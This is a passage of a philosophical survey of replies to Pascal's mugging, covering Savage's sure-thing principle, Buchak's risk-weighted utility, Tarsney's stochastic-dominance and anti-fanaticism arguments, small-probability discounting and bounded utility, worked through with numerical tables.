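Unlike the opportunity-cost reply, the sure-thing reply doesn't require another long shot that is better than the mugger's. Keeping the wallet gives Pascal one happy day for certain, and he may prefer that day to a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of any prize, however large. He can keep the same credence and accept the mugger's arithmetic, but deny that it determines what he should prefer.

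This means rejecting fanaticism, so Pascal needs a theory of choice that permits his preference and still works when very little is certain.

### Savage's principle

The reply has almost the same name as the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1954. Under that principle, if you would prefer one option to another whatever you might learn, you should prefer it before you learn anything. In Savage's example, a businessman is considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy it without waiting for the result.

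The principle does not settle whether Pascal should pay the mugger, because neither option is better in both cases. Pascal does better by paying if the mugger is honest and by keeping his wallet if the mugger is lying.

A preference for certainty can in fact violate Savage's principle. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in 1953 with choices between large sums of money, and the example works equally well with happy days. Suppose you draw one of 100 numbered tickets, after choosing between a safe option and a gamble:

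| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| First choice: gamble | 1 day | 0 days | 2 days |
| Second choice: safe | 0 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Second choice: gamble | 0 days | 0 days | 2 days |

Someone who values certainty may choose the safe option in the first choice, where they can be sure of a day, and gamble in the second, where they can't be sure of anything. But tickets 1–89 don't affect which option is better in either choice, and for the other eleven tickets the two choices are identical. Under Savage's principle, they should therefore prefer the same option in both choices, the one they would prefer if they knew they had drawn one of those eleven.

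So Pascal can appeal to certainty itself only if he gives up Savage's sure-thing principle. A fanatic can't easily object to this, because St. Petersburg games lead fanatics to violate the unrestricted version of the principle too.

### Giving less weight to small chances

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that permits the pattern in Allais's example. The agent has a utility function and a risk function r, which converts each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. The agent evaluates an option by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each further gain in utility, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain gains count for less than they do in expected utility.

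With r(p) = p², the safe option in the first choice is worth 1. The gamble has a 0.99 chance of at least one day and a 0.1 chance of a second day, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, and the agent chooses the safe option. In the second choice, the safe option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the gamble is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so the agent chooses the gamble.

This sort of caution forces the mugger to promise more, but he can still succeed. A chance p of a prize with utility V, and nothing otherwise, is worth r(p) × V. For Pascal, r(10⁻¹⁶) = 10⁻³², so the promise of 10¹⁸ days is worth only 10⁻¹⁴ of a day, and he refuses. If the mugger then promises 10³⁴ days, the offer is worth 100 days, as the original offer was under expected utility. For any risk function, if r(p) is above zero, any V greater than w/r(p) is enough to win a wallet worth w. An agent for whom r(p) is zero ignores the chance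 altogether, which is a different defence. Buchak's theory is also compatible with a ceiling on utility, though she worried that adding one would look ad hoc.

Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, argue that expected utility theory forbids some reasonable preferences. They also object that Buchak's theory violates Betweenness, the principle that if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent to letting chance decide between them.

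To see the violation, take r(p) = p² again. One day for certain is worth 1 to the agent, and so is an even chance of four days, because 0.5² × 4 = 1. Suppose a coin toss decides which of these the agent gets. It then has a 3/4 chance of at least one day and a 1/4 chance of three more, which is worth (3/4)² × 1 + (1/4)² × 3 = 0.75. The agent would give up almost a quarter of a day to avoid tossing a coin between two options it considers equally good.

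Bottomley and Williamson defend a different theory, weighted-linear utility, which economists developed in the 1970s. It gives a weight to each outcome, whereas Buchak's risk function applies to probabilities. An option's value is the average utility of its outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability times its weight. The theory satisfies Betweenness, but it too conflicts with Savage's principle.

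Whether it stops the mugger depends on how fast the weights fall as outcomes improve. Suppose, for illustration, that every outcome up to a million happy days has a weight of 1, and that a larger outcome of V days has a weight of 10⁶/V. If each day adds one unit of utility, a chance p of V days, and nothing otherwise, is worth

(p × 10⁶/V × V) / (p × 10⁶/V + 1 − p) = 10⁶p / (1 − p + 10⁶p/V)

The V in the numerator cancels, so the offer's value stays below 10⁶p/(1 − p) however large the prize is. For Pascal's credence, that limit is about 10⁻¹⁰ of a day. He can therefore refuse every promise, even though his utility has no upper limit and a billion days for certain are worth a billion to him. This is a pure form of the sure-thing reply, because the prize loses value only when it is uncertain.

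The drawback is severe timidity. At p = 1/2 the limit is a million days, so this agent would rather have 1,000,001 days for certain than an even chance of any number of days. Weights that fall more slowly make the agent less timid but can leave it open to the mugging again. If the weights fall only as one divided by the square root of V, the value of the long shot grows without limit, and the agent will hand over the wallet for a large enough promise.

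### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney's theory in *Exceeding Expectations* supports the reply without any special weights. Under this theory, an agent may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. Keeping the wallet gives Pascal a better chance of at least one happy day, and paying gives him a better chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, so neither option dominates and he may choose either.

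Taken alone, this rule seems far too lax. It doesn't even require someone to prefer a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 0.51 chance of saving ten. But the rule becomes stricter once we account for the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world.

Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Doing nothing avoids the risk of a death, so neither option dominates when you consider only their own effects. Now suppose you care about the total value of the world and are very unsure what it is. For any level of total value, the gamble lifts the world to at least that level if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by no more than two lives. It drops the world below that level if it fails and the rest of the world is above the level by less than one life.

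Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble's effect on the chance of reaching the level depends on how much value the rest of the world is likely to contain. If your uncertainty about that value is spread widely and smoothly, it is about twice as likely to fall in the two-life range below the level as in the one-life range above it. The gamble then makes the world more likely to reach that level. If the same is true at every level, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

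For this example, it is enough that the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a span of three lives. A normal curve fails this test because its density falls by ever larger factors far from the centre. A curve whose tails shrink no faster than an exponential passes if it is wide enough. Tarsney argues that our uncertainty should have such tails. For instance, there is no known upper limit on the size of the universe, and so none on how many creatures it contains. If you give any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution, it will dominate your overall distribution at the extremes.

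Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt used the same effect to push moderates towards long shots, but the effect has a limit. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a chance p of saving a vast number. If your uncertainty about the world's total value spans roughly s lives, saving the one life has a chance of up to roughly 1/s of raising that total to a given level, while the long shot's chance of doing so can't exceed p, however large the prize. If p is well below 1/s, saving the one life gives a better chance of reaching some levels near the middle of the range, so the long shot doesn't dominate.

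Tarsney compares an ordinary gamble with an extreme one, for an agent who is 95% sure that the value of the rest of the world is within 500 lives of a central estimate. The ordinary gamble has a 0.5 chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving two lives. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523. The extreme gamble is the same except that success would save 2,000 lives. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.00025, but it dominates only if p is above about 0.003, twelve times the expected-value threshold.

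Tarsney suggests that the real width is at least a billion lives, which puts the threshold for one sure life at around 10⁻⁹. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day. Balfour's mugger in the pub counts a life as 20,000 days, and at that rate the threshold for the wallet is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is well below that, so he may refuse no matter how much the mugger promises.

But if the mugger asks for only a thousandth of a day of happiness, about a minute and a half, the threshold drops to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. This is below Pascal's credence, so a large enough promise makes paying the dominant option. Greater uncertainty about the world also lowers the threshold. Tarsney thinks a billion lives is probably a large underestimate of the width, and at a trillion lives the threshold for the whole wallet also falls to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Pascal would then have to pay under any theory that respects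 stochastic dominance.

This version of the reply protects Pascal much better if he cares only about his own happiness, as he seems to in Bostrom's dialogue. The relevant uncertainty is then about how the rest of his life will go. If it spans about 10,000 days, the threshold probability for giving up one sure day is around one in 10,000, and the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is far below that. The protection weakens as Pascal cares more about the world at large.

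### When no outcome is certain

The reply has so far left out Pascal's uncertainty about the rest of his life. Even if he keeps the wallet, he might fall ill next week or live to ninety. He can be sure only that, however his life turns out, it will contain one more happy day than it would without the money.

Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that real choices usually have this form. A voter's candidate already has some chance of winning, and one more vote raises it slightly. Someone who stays at home and watches television for an hour instead gets a slightly more enjoyable version of whichever result occurs, rather than a certain outcome. Similarly, a donor who gives cash to poor families instead of trying to prevent human extinction makes the world a little better whether or not humanity survives.

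The table compares a choice that includes a certain outcome with one that doesn't.

| | Safe option | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| With a certain outcome | 1 day for certain | 0.2% chance of 1,000 days, otherwise none |
| Without a certain outcome | 49.9% chance of 1,001 days, otherwise 1 day | 50.1% chance of 1,000 days, otherwise none |

In both rows, the long shot has an expected value one day higher than the safe option, and it raises the chance of a long life by 0.2 percentage points. Every outcome in the second row is fairly likely, so a rule of ignoring improbable outcomes doesn't apply there. But anyone who thinks 0.2% is too small to justify giving up a sure day in the first row seems to have the same reason to keep the extra day in the second.

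The sure-thing reply therefore needs a more general form. There must be some improvement, such as an extra happy day, and some probability p above zero, such that you always prefer getting the improvement in every outcome to shifting a probability of p or less from a worse outcome to a better one. This must hold no matter how bad the worse outcome is, how good the better one is, or how likely each was to begin with. Tarsney calls this condition general anti-fanaticism.

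Risk-weighted utility can't follow this rule if utility is unbounded, even if r is zero for small probabilities. Because r rises from 0 to 1 over the probability scale, if we divide that scale into n equal steps, r must rise by at least 1/n over at least one of them. If Pascal's chance of a wonderful life is at the bottom of that step, a mugger can offer to raise it by 1/n. Pascal should pay if the wonderful life is better than the alternative by more than n times the price.

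The weighted-linear agent from the earlier example handles near-certainty badly. Suppose he has a 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ chance of living 10²³ happy days and otherwise gets nothing. He values this prospect at less than 10²² days, but he would value 10²³ days for certain at the full 10²³. He would therefore give up far more than a happy day to remove the last 10⁻¹⁶ of risk.

### The general rule leads to a cycle

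These failures are no accident of the two theories. Tarsney proves that no set of preferences can satisfy the general rule together with three modest assumptions:

- **Acyclicity**: if you prefer B to A, C to B, and so on up to Z, you don't prefer A to Z.
- **Minimal dominance**: if one outcome is better than another, you prefer getting the better one for certain to getting the worse one for certain.
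- **No best outcome**: for every outcome, some other outcome is better.

The argument uses n equally likely states of the world, where n is a whole number large enough that 1/n is no greater than p, the probability in the general rule. The table has four states because we assume, for simplicity, that the rule covers shifts of up to one quarter. Its numbers are extra happy years, and one extra year is the improvement that the rule requires us to prefer.

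| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A and B both improve on a prospect that gives five years in three states and none in the fourth. Adding a year to every outcome produces B, which gives six years in three states and one in the fourth. Moving a probability of one quarter from no years to five produces A, which gives five years for certain. Under the general rule, you take the sure improvement of one year, so you prefer B to A.

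The same reasoning applies to each later row. Moving from B to C adds a year in every state and then takes five years away in state 2. Moving from C to D does the same with state 3, and moving from D to E with state 4. Under the rule, you should accept each loss in one state in exchange for the extra year in all of them, so you prefer C to B, D to C and E to D.

But E gives four years for certain, and A gives five. By minimal dominance you prefer A to E, which completes a cycle and violates acyclicity.

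If the rule covers only shifts of 10⁻¹⁶ or less, the table needs ten quadrillion columns, but the proof is the same. The final loss can also be much larger than one year, because the rule applies however much one state loses. If you start with 1,000 years for certain, and each step adds a year in every state but takes 1,000 years from a different state, you have only four years after four steps. A parallel proof for threats replaces improvements with worsenings and assumes that there is no worst outcome.

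The philosopher Derek Parfit used a similar construction against the view that a large benefit to one person outweighs tiny benefits to any number of people. Suppose you must repeatedly choose between giving one person an extra year of life and giving everyone in a population of a million an extra minute. If you choose the year a million times, for a different person each time, everyone gains one year, but choosing the minute each time would have given everyone a million minutes, or nearly two years. A defender of the view can reply that some small benefits never add up to a large one, just as perhaps no number of licks of a lollipop equals a close friendship. Tarsney notes that this kind of reply does not work for small probabilities, since n shifts of 1/n always add up to certainty.

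The assumptions are weaker than those of the continuum argument. You might reject the idea that there is no best outcome if you hold that only suffering matters, so that a world without any could not be better. You could also reject minimal dominance by treating all sufficiently good outcomes as equal when making risky choices, so that improvements beyond, say, a trillion long and happy lives would count for nothing. Tarsney finds this implausible.

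He thinks acyclicity is the easiest of the three to give up, though doing so is still a serious problem. A cycle may at least be very long. Someone who ignores differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ may have no cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so an adversary would need a great many trades to exploit them. If we keep all three assumptions, we must give up some refusals in the series. At some point, a small shift in probability must not be worse than the sure improvement.

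### A range of permissible attitudes

Tarsney (2026) concludes in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to long shots. You may prefer a certain good to a tiny chance of any prize, however large, for instance because your utility function levels off, or you may have no settled preference between them. But you may not be a fanatic without limit, because that leads to choices that are sure to turn out worse than an available alternative. You also may not follow the general sure-thing rule everywhere, because that leads to a cycle.

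Why should it be reasonable to prefer the sure good? Tarsney gives the example of a black hole that will destroy the Earth in fifty years. Humanity can build only one of two starships. The first will work only if one theory of physics is true, and the second only if an equally likely rival theory is true. If the first theory is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, whereas if the second is true, we are probably alone.

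The choice of ship does not change any particular person's chances. Tarsney nevertheless thinks it reasonable to prefer the second ship, even at some extra cost, because intelligent life is then very likely to survive somewhere, whereas with the first ship there is an even chance that it will disappear from the universe. Someone who chooses the second ship cares about the probability that the world will be good enough, and the same concern might lead someone to keep a certain good instead of taking a long shot. The example also casts doubt on arguments like Kowalczyk's about the islanders, which judge a choice by considering each person's chances separately.

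Having no settled preference is different from being indifferent. If Pascal were indifferent between the wallet and the mugger's offer, one extra coin in the wallet would make him prefer to keep it, but if he has no settled preference, the coin may leave him undecided. Gaps in his preferences can seem dangerous because a series of choices might leave him with something clearly worse than what he started with.

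Tarsney's earlier paper describes how to prevent this by treating each choice as a commitment. Suppose someone facing the five options in the table starts with only one preference, for A over E. She may trade A for B, B for C, and C for D. Each trade commits her to ranking the new option at least as high as the old one, so she now ranks D at least as high as A, and therefore above E. She has acted on the preference for sure improvements in three of the four trades, but she refuses to trade D for E and so avoids the certain loss.

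A rational agent can follow fanaticism more closely than the general sure-thing rule. For any finite list of options, the agent may rank them exactly as expected value does, for example by using a utility function that rises in a straight line up to some incomprehensibly large number of lives and levels off only beyond it. The agent can't follow the general sure-thing rule on every finite list, because some lists, such as the one in the table, produce a cycle.

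In practice, the permission to refuse long shots is limited because Tarsney also requires every agent to respect stochastic dominance. He compares spending $3,500 on public health, which saves about one life, with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. He cautiously estimates that the second option has roughly a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of securing a vast future for humanity, while a more optimistic estimate is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹². The threshold for dominance lies between these figures. He suspects that a careful analysis would favour reducing the risk, in which case even people who dislike long shots should take this one.

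When the possibilities are more remote, you have more freedom not to maximize expected value. For example, at any moment you might be carrying a new germ that causes you no symptoms but could wipe out humanity. Maximizing expected value could require you to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work every day. Tarsney thinks these precautions probably reduce the risk too little, compared with the sacrifice, to be dominant, so you may still go to the restaurant.

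Pascal's position in the alley is similar, as long as his credence is below the threshold. He may keep the wallet however much the mugger promises, and the mugger can't show that he is irrational by pointing to a surplus of 99 units.

But he may also pay. If he has no settled preference, refusing 10¹⁸ days commits him to refusing 10¹⁷ days at the same odds and price, since that offer is worse, but not to refusing 10²⁰. The mugger can keep raising his promise, hoping that Pascal will eventually accept, and if he does, Arnauld could not call the choice irrational. To be sure of keeping his wallet, Pascal has to settle in advance on a preference that no prize can overturn.

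## Ignoring remote possibilities and capping utility

Two changes to the decision rule would give Pascal such a preference. He could treat every probability below some threshold as zero, so that the size of a prize that improbable doesn't matter. Or he could cap his utility, so that no prize is good enough to make up for a very small chance of getting it. Either way, he can keep his credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and still refuse every promise. But both changes also affect choices that involve no mugger, and most of the objections concern those choices.

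### A threshold for small chances

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring remote possibilities as a solution to the St. Petersburg game. In the simplest form of small-probability discounting, you assume that no outcome with a probability below some threshold will happen, then maximise expected utility as usual. If Pascal's credence is below the threshold, the mugger's offer is worth 0 × V, which is zero for every finite V.

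The philosopher Nicholas Smith defended a permissive version in 2014, under which a rational agent may ignore such chances but doesn't have to. Pascal may therefore keep his wallet. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should ignore them, which means that Pascal should keep it.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes several proposals for the threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risk of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought worried nobody. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, but lets each person set their own threshold within reason. At Monton's suggested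 threshold, the St. Petersburg game is worth about 50 units, because only the first 50 tosses count.

Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is a fifth of Monton's threshold, so he refuses. But evidence six times as likely if the mugger is honest as if he is lying would lift Pascal's credence above the threshold, and he would then hand over his wallet for a large enough promise. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that a long shot just above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than one just below it. Making the threshold vague, as Barrett proposes, doesn't change this, because an agent with unbounded utility still behaves like a fanatic about every chance that is clearly large enough to count.

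### How finely to divide the possibilities

In a lottery with 10¹⁶ tickets, one of which will certainly win, each ticket has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance, which is below Monton's threshold. If Pascal lists the possible results by ticket number, then under the rule he should ignore every one of them, although one is bound to happen. If he lists them as "my ticket wins" and "another ticket wins", he should ignore only the first. What the rule requires therefore depends on how he describes the results, even though the lottery is the same.

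Ignoring remote possibilities causes the same problem for ordinary prospects. Beckstead and Thomas consider an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a minute probability. Someone who ignores improbable outcomes will value the chance highly if they count all these ways as one outcome, but at nothing if they count each separately.

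One could compare the probabilities of outcomes with each other rather than with a fixed threshold, for example by ignoring any outcome that is a quadrillion times less likely than the most likely one. Tarsney objects that the result still changes if we split one likely outcome into many unlikely ones. Kosonen considers grouping outcomes by their utility, so that all the tickets that leave Pascal equally well off count as one outcome. This solves the lottery case, but if each ticket came with a slightly different consolation prize, each would again count as a separate outcome.

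Giving a real chance no weight is odd, even with a settled way of dividing the possibilities. Yoaav Isaacs objected in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) that people who do this will take terrible risks for almost nothing, such as accepting a penny to press a button with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of destroying the Earth. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that they would be indifferent between that risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one that is equally unlikely.

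They would also see no reason to prefer a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize to no ticket, although the ticket can only help them. Monton's rule can use neglected chances to break ties, but this has no effect when the alternative is slightly better in some other way, as it is for someone offered the penny.

### Ignoring the tails

Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, called tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. Tail discounting ranks a prospect's possible payoffs from worst to best. A payoff is in the right tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the left tail if the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. Tail discounting then calculates expected value assuming that the payoff will be in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties.

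This no longer depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. In the lottery with consolation prizes, Pascal would set aside only the few best and worst results. The mugger's prize is in the right tail, so Pascal ignores it.

But tail discounting keeps the jump that Wilkinson objected to. A prize whose probability is just below the threshold, however large, is no better than a trivial good whose probability is just above it.

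Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, raises a more general difficulty. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, and ignoring them all would be absurd, so a discounter needs a way to decide which to ignore. Cibinel argues that the discounter will have either fanatical verdicts or cyclic preferences.

Tail discounting leads to fanatical verdicts when the prize is already fairly likely. If humanity has a 50% chance of a vast and happy future, Pascal must weigh a mugger's offer to raise that chance by 10⁻¹⁶ just as an expected value maximiser would.

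To avoid this, he could ignore small chances of making a difference, as Barrett prefers. The mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ then drops out whatever humanity's prospects are. But Barrett gives an example, based on Cibinel's argument, in which this method produces a cycle. Suppose for simplicity that an agent ignores chances of 5% or less and values every dollar equally:

| | Probability 90% | Probability 5% | Probability 5% |
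|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Medium | $1,000,050 | $1,000,050 | $50 |
| Hot | $1,000,100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent who starts with Cold will prefer Medium, which adds $50 and has only a 5% chance of losing the million. An agent who starts with Medium will prefer Hot for the same reason. But compared with Cold, Hot has a 10% chance of losing the million, which is too large to ignore, so the agent prefers Cold to Hot.

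### Paying to avoid a free choice

Kosonen's *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) argues that discounters can lose money even without a cycle. Barrett illustrates the problem with two boxes, again for an agent who ignores chances of 5% or less:

| | Probability 5% | Probability 5% | Probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

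The agent ignores the 5% chance of a million dollars and the 5% chance of nothing, so it values Risky at $20. It values Safe at (0.1 × 1,000) + (0.9 × 10) = $109, so it prefers Safe.

Suppose the agent can wait to learn whether the 90% case holds and then take either box for free. If it holds, Risky is better because it contains $20 and Safe contains $10. If it doesn't, Risky is still better because it has an even chance of containing a million dollars, which is too likely to ignore. The agent can predict that they will choose Risky if they wait, but at the moment Risky seems worth only $20. They will therefore pay a fee to take Safe now, even though they could take it for free after waiting.

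Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the problem, because one can always put a lottery inside another lottery until the chance of the prize is small enough to ignore. Barrett responds that fanatics also have preferences they know they will reverse, as with the two St. Petersburg games. This is a fair reply to a fanatic, but not to someone with bounded utility, who can avoid both problems. Even the fanatic's problem differs in that it comes from games with infinitely many outcomes, while the discounter's can arise with only three.

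Small chances can also add up across people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone in the crowd enjoys a moment of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible. If we ignore negligible chances, the shot is better for each of them, yet it will very probably injure somebody. In another example, many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping an approaching asteroid. Together they would almost certainly succeed, but each operator ignores the chance of making a difference and does nothing.

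The operators could instead ask whether all of them together have a good chance of success. This would save the Earth, but it makes each operator's duty depend on how many others there are, even if the others are too far away to influence. A lone operator with the same chance of success as any one of them would have no reason to try.

### Mugger and Moonshot

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a probability threshold at all. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two offers. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She promises to release it in return for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days.

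Suppose the two offers have the same expected value and about the same tiny chance of success. Kaczmarek would back away from the man but play the warlord's game, and expects many people to feel the same. A fanatic has to accept both offers, and someone who discounts small probabilities must also treat them alike. If the difference in our reactions is justified, something other than probability must explain it.

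Kaczmarek's explanation is that snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of the world and interdimensional magic doesn't. Ten heads in a row are similarly unlikely but unremarkable, since each toss has to land heads or tails. A first version of the proposal lets you ignore events that would require a large enough revision to your model of the world if they happened. The largest revisions concern laws of nature. If invisible goblins turned out to pull objects to the ground, rockets would still need fuel and bees would still pollinate flowers, but you would have been wrong about gravity.

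This version fails when you are unsure which model is right. String theory and loop quantum gravity are competing theories of how gravity behaves at the smallest scales. Suppose you find them equally plausible and have built a device that will destroy the world when switched on if string theory is true, but do nothing if loop quantum gravity is true. If the disaster's distance from your model is 1 under string theory and 100 under loop quantum gravity, the average distance is 50.5. That might seem far-fetched enough to ignore, but it would be wrong to switch on a device with a 50% chance of ending the world.

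Averages can go wrong in a stranger way. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and you may ignore any event with an average distance above 100:

| | Your credence | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 49% | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Model B | 49% | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| Model C | 2% | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Average distance | | 102.49 | 98.02 | 102.49 |

You may then ignore Events 1 and 3 and bet everything on Event 2, although the only model that supports it has a credence of 2%.

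Kaczmarek therefore uses probability again, but applies it to models instead of events. An outcome is outlandish if it can happen only in models that together receive a tiny share of your credence. The disaster in the garage is not outlandish, because you have 50% credence in string theory. Snow in Los Angeles is not outlandish either, because it is a rare event in models you firmly believe. The spell works only in models you think are almost certainly false, so you may treat the mugger's offer as a sure loss of your pocket change.

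This explains the two reactions, but it needs a threshold for models, which seems no easier to set than one for events. It also depends on what a model may contain. If a believable model allowed one miracle in 10¹⁶ attempts, the mugger's spell would be a rare event in that model, just like the snow. Kaczmarek rules this out by requiring each model to describe laws without exceptions.

Because the principle permits you to ignore outlandish outcomes but doesn't require it, it also allows some odd choices. Suppose two outlandish bets are equally likely to pay, and the first pays twice as much. You may ignore the first prize but not the second, and so choose the worse bet. Requiring everyone to ignore outlandish prizes would prevent this, but Kaczmarek is inclined to let people take a chance on them if they wish.

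The principle is meant to stop muggers from winning by making ever larger promises. Kaczmarek doesn't claim that it stops every fraud, and the warlord, for example, may be lying about the medicine. A mugger who starts with a mundane story must eventually resort to fantasy if he keeps raising the prize, because there is a limit to what one person can realistically do. But the story told by Balfour's mugger in the pub involves only a plague, a vaccine and a future of 10¹⁶ lives. If those fit Pascal's model of the world, Pascal has to consider the offer's expected value and may have to buy the pint.

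Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* also tests for something like far-fetchedness, based on whether a possibility would be abnormal rather than whether it is improbable. Kaczmarek reads Smith's theory as allowing you to ignore the chance of snow in Moonshot, so the two proposals disagree about the case that motivates Kaczmarek's.

### What Pascal knows

Another proposal, which Hong explores in *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024), is to ignore every possibility you know to be false, rather than those that are far-fetched, and maximise expected utility over the rest. If Pascal knows that the mugger won't deliver, the promise is worth nothing to him. He can still respond to evidence, because if the sky opened, he would no longer know that the mugger was lying.

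Many philosophers hold that you don't know your lottery ticket will lose, however bad the odds, because for all you know it will be the one drawn. Kosonen points out that the knowledge test can prevent fanaticism in every case only if people can know such things, since a long shot may be a fair lottery with an enormous prize. The test therefore brings back a probability threshold, perhaps a vague one that varies with context, at which a belief about a lottery becomes knowledge.

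It also brings back the money pump. Suppose ticket A pays a fortune if you guess all seven lottery numbers, and ticket B pays a modest sum if you guess at least five. You know that A will lose, but you don't know that B will. You hold B, and if you turn out to have five numbers right, someone will offer to swap it for A. You would then accept, because you would need only two more numbers and would no longer know that A will lose. But you now regard A as worthless, so you will pay to prevent the offer, even though you could have kept B for free.

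A defender can avoid this by holding that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. To know that A will lose, you would then have to be sure that no result will undermine that knowledge. Since you might guess five numbers correctly, you don't know that A will lose, and A is worth something from the start. But this makes it harder to know things about lotteries, so you would have to evaluate more long shots by their expected utility.

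### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility leaves every chance in the calculation and limits how much any prize can add to it. Let M be the ceiling and w the value of the wallet. If Pascal's credence in the mugger is p, no promise can be worth more than p × M, so every promise fails if

p × M < w, or equivalently p < w/M

For example, suppose Pascal gives n happy days a utility of 10⁶ × n/(n + 10⁶). One day is worth about one unit, a million days are worth half a million units, and no number of days is worth a full million. The wallet is worth one day, so w/M is about 10⁻⁶. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, any promise is worth less than 10⁻¹⁰ units, so Pascal refuses.

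The ceiling gives no such guarantee when p is greater than w/M. If Pascal thought a stranger had a 1 in 100,000 chance of delivering, a promise of 112,000 happy days, or about 300 years, would win his wallet. If the ceiling were 10²⁰ units instead of a million, w/M would be 10⁻²⁰, and Bostrom's mugger could succeed at the original credence of 10⁻¹⁶ by making a large enough promise.

Bounded utility has the strongest formal support of any defence here. Kosonen notes that standard sets of axioms for expected utility theory require it. Bounded utility also gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value, and people who use it don't pay to avoid learning which box is better. Tarsney cites the economist Robert Aumann, who defended it on intuitive grounds as well. Aumann wrote in 1977 that with unbounded utility, someone could prefer a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of some prize, and otherwise death, to a long,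 happy and useful life. He found this about as hard to accept as infinite utility.

### Your own life and everyone's

A cap on utility makes Pascal refuse Bostrom's mugger, whatever the promise, only if it is below the value of 10¹⁶ happy days. If he cares only about himself, such a cap is easy to accept, since 10¹⁶ days is about 27 trillion years. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of one's own life have bounded value, but they consider it a serious view and cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for a classic statement of it.

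The same ceiling has a very different effect if Pascal cares about everyone. At 20,000 days to a life, the 10¹⁶ future lives in Balfour's story contain 2 × 10²⁰ days, which is 20,000 times the ceiling. Pascal would have to value the survival of all those people at less than a 20,000th of the sum of their days. Barrett objects that this is morally arbitrary, because a person's life matters no less when many other people exist.

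Defenders of a cap can answer that value and utility differ. Each additional happy life may add the same value to the world, while utility measures how much weight that value gets in a risky choice. On this view, a cautious person can agree that 10²⁷ lives are vastly better than 1,000 and still refuse to gamble on them.

The answer is less convincing when the gamble is a good one. Barrett imagines a research project with a 90% chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives, and a charity that will certainly save 1,000. If 1,000 lives would already bring the world close enough to the ceiling, an agent with bounded utility must choose the charity. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a coin toss decides between an extremely long happy life and a short period of misery:

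| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second option | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the first option is better, because the other 10⁸⁰ years add less utility than one second of misery takes away. This hardly seems like reasonable caution when the only extra risk is a second of discomfort.

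A defender can avoid these verdicts by raising the ceiling M until 1,000 lives, or 10¹⁰ years, is far below it. But raising M lowers w/M, which weakens the protection against muggers. For someone who cares only about their own life, a wide range of ceilings is high enough for ordinary choices and low enough to stop Bostrom's mugger, but there may be no such ceiling for someone who cares about all future generations.

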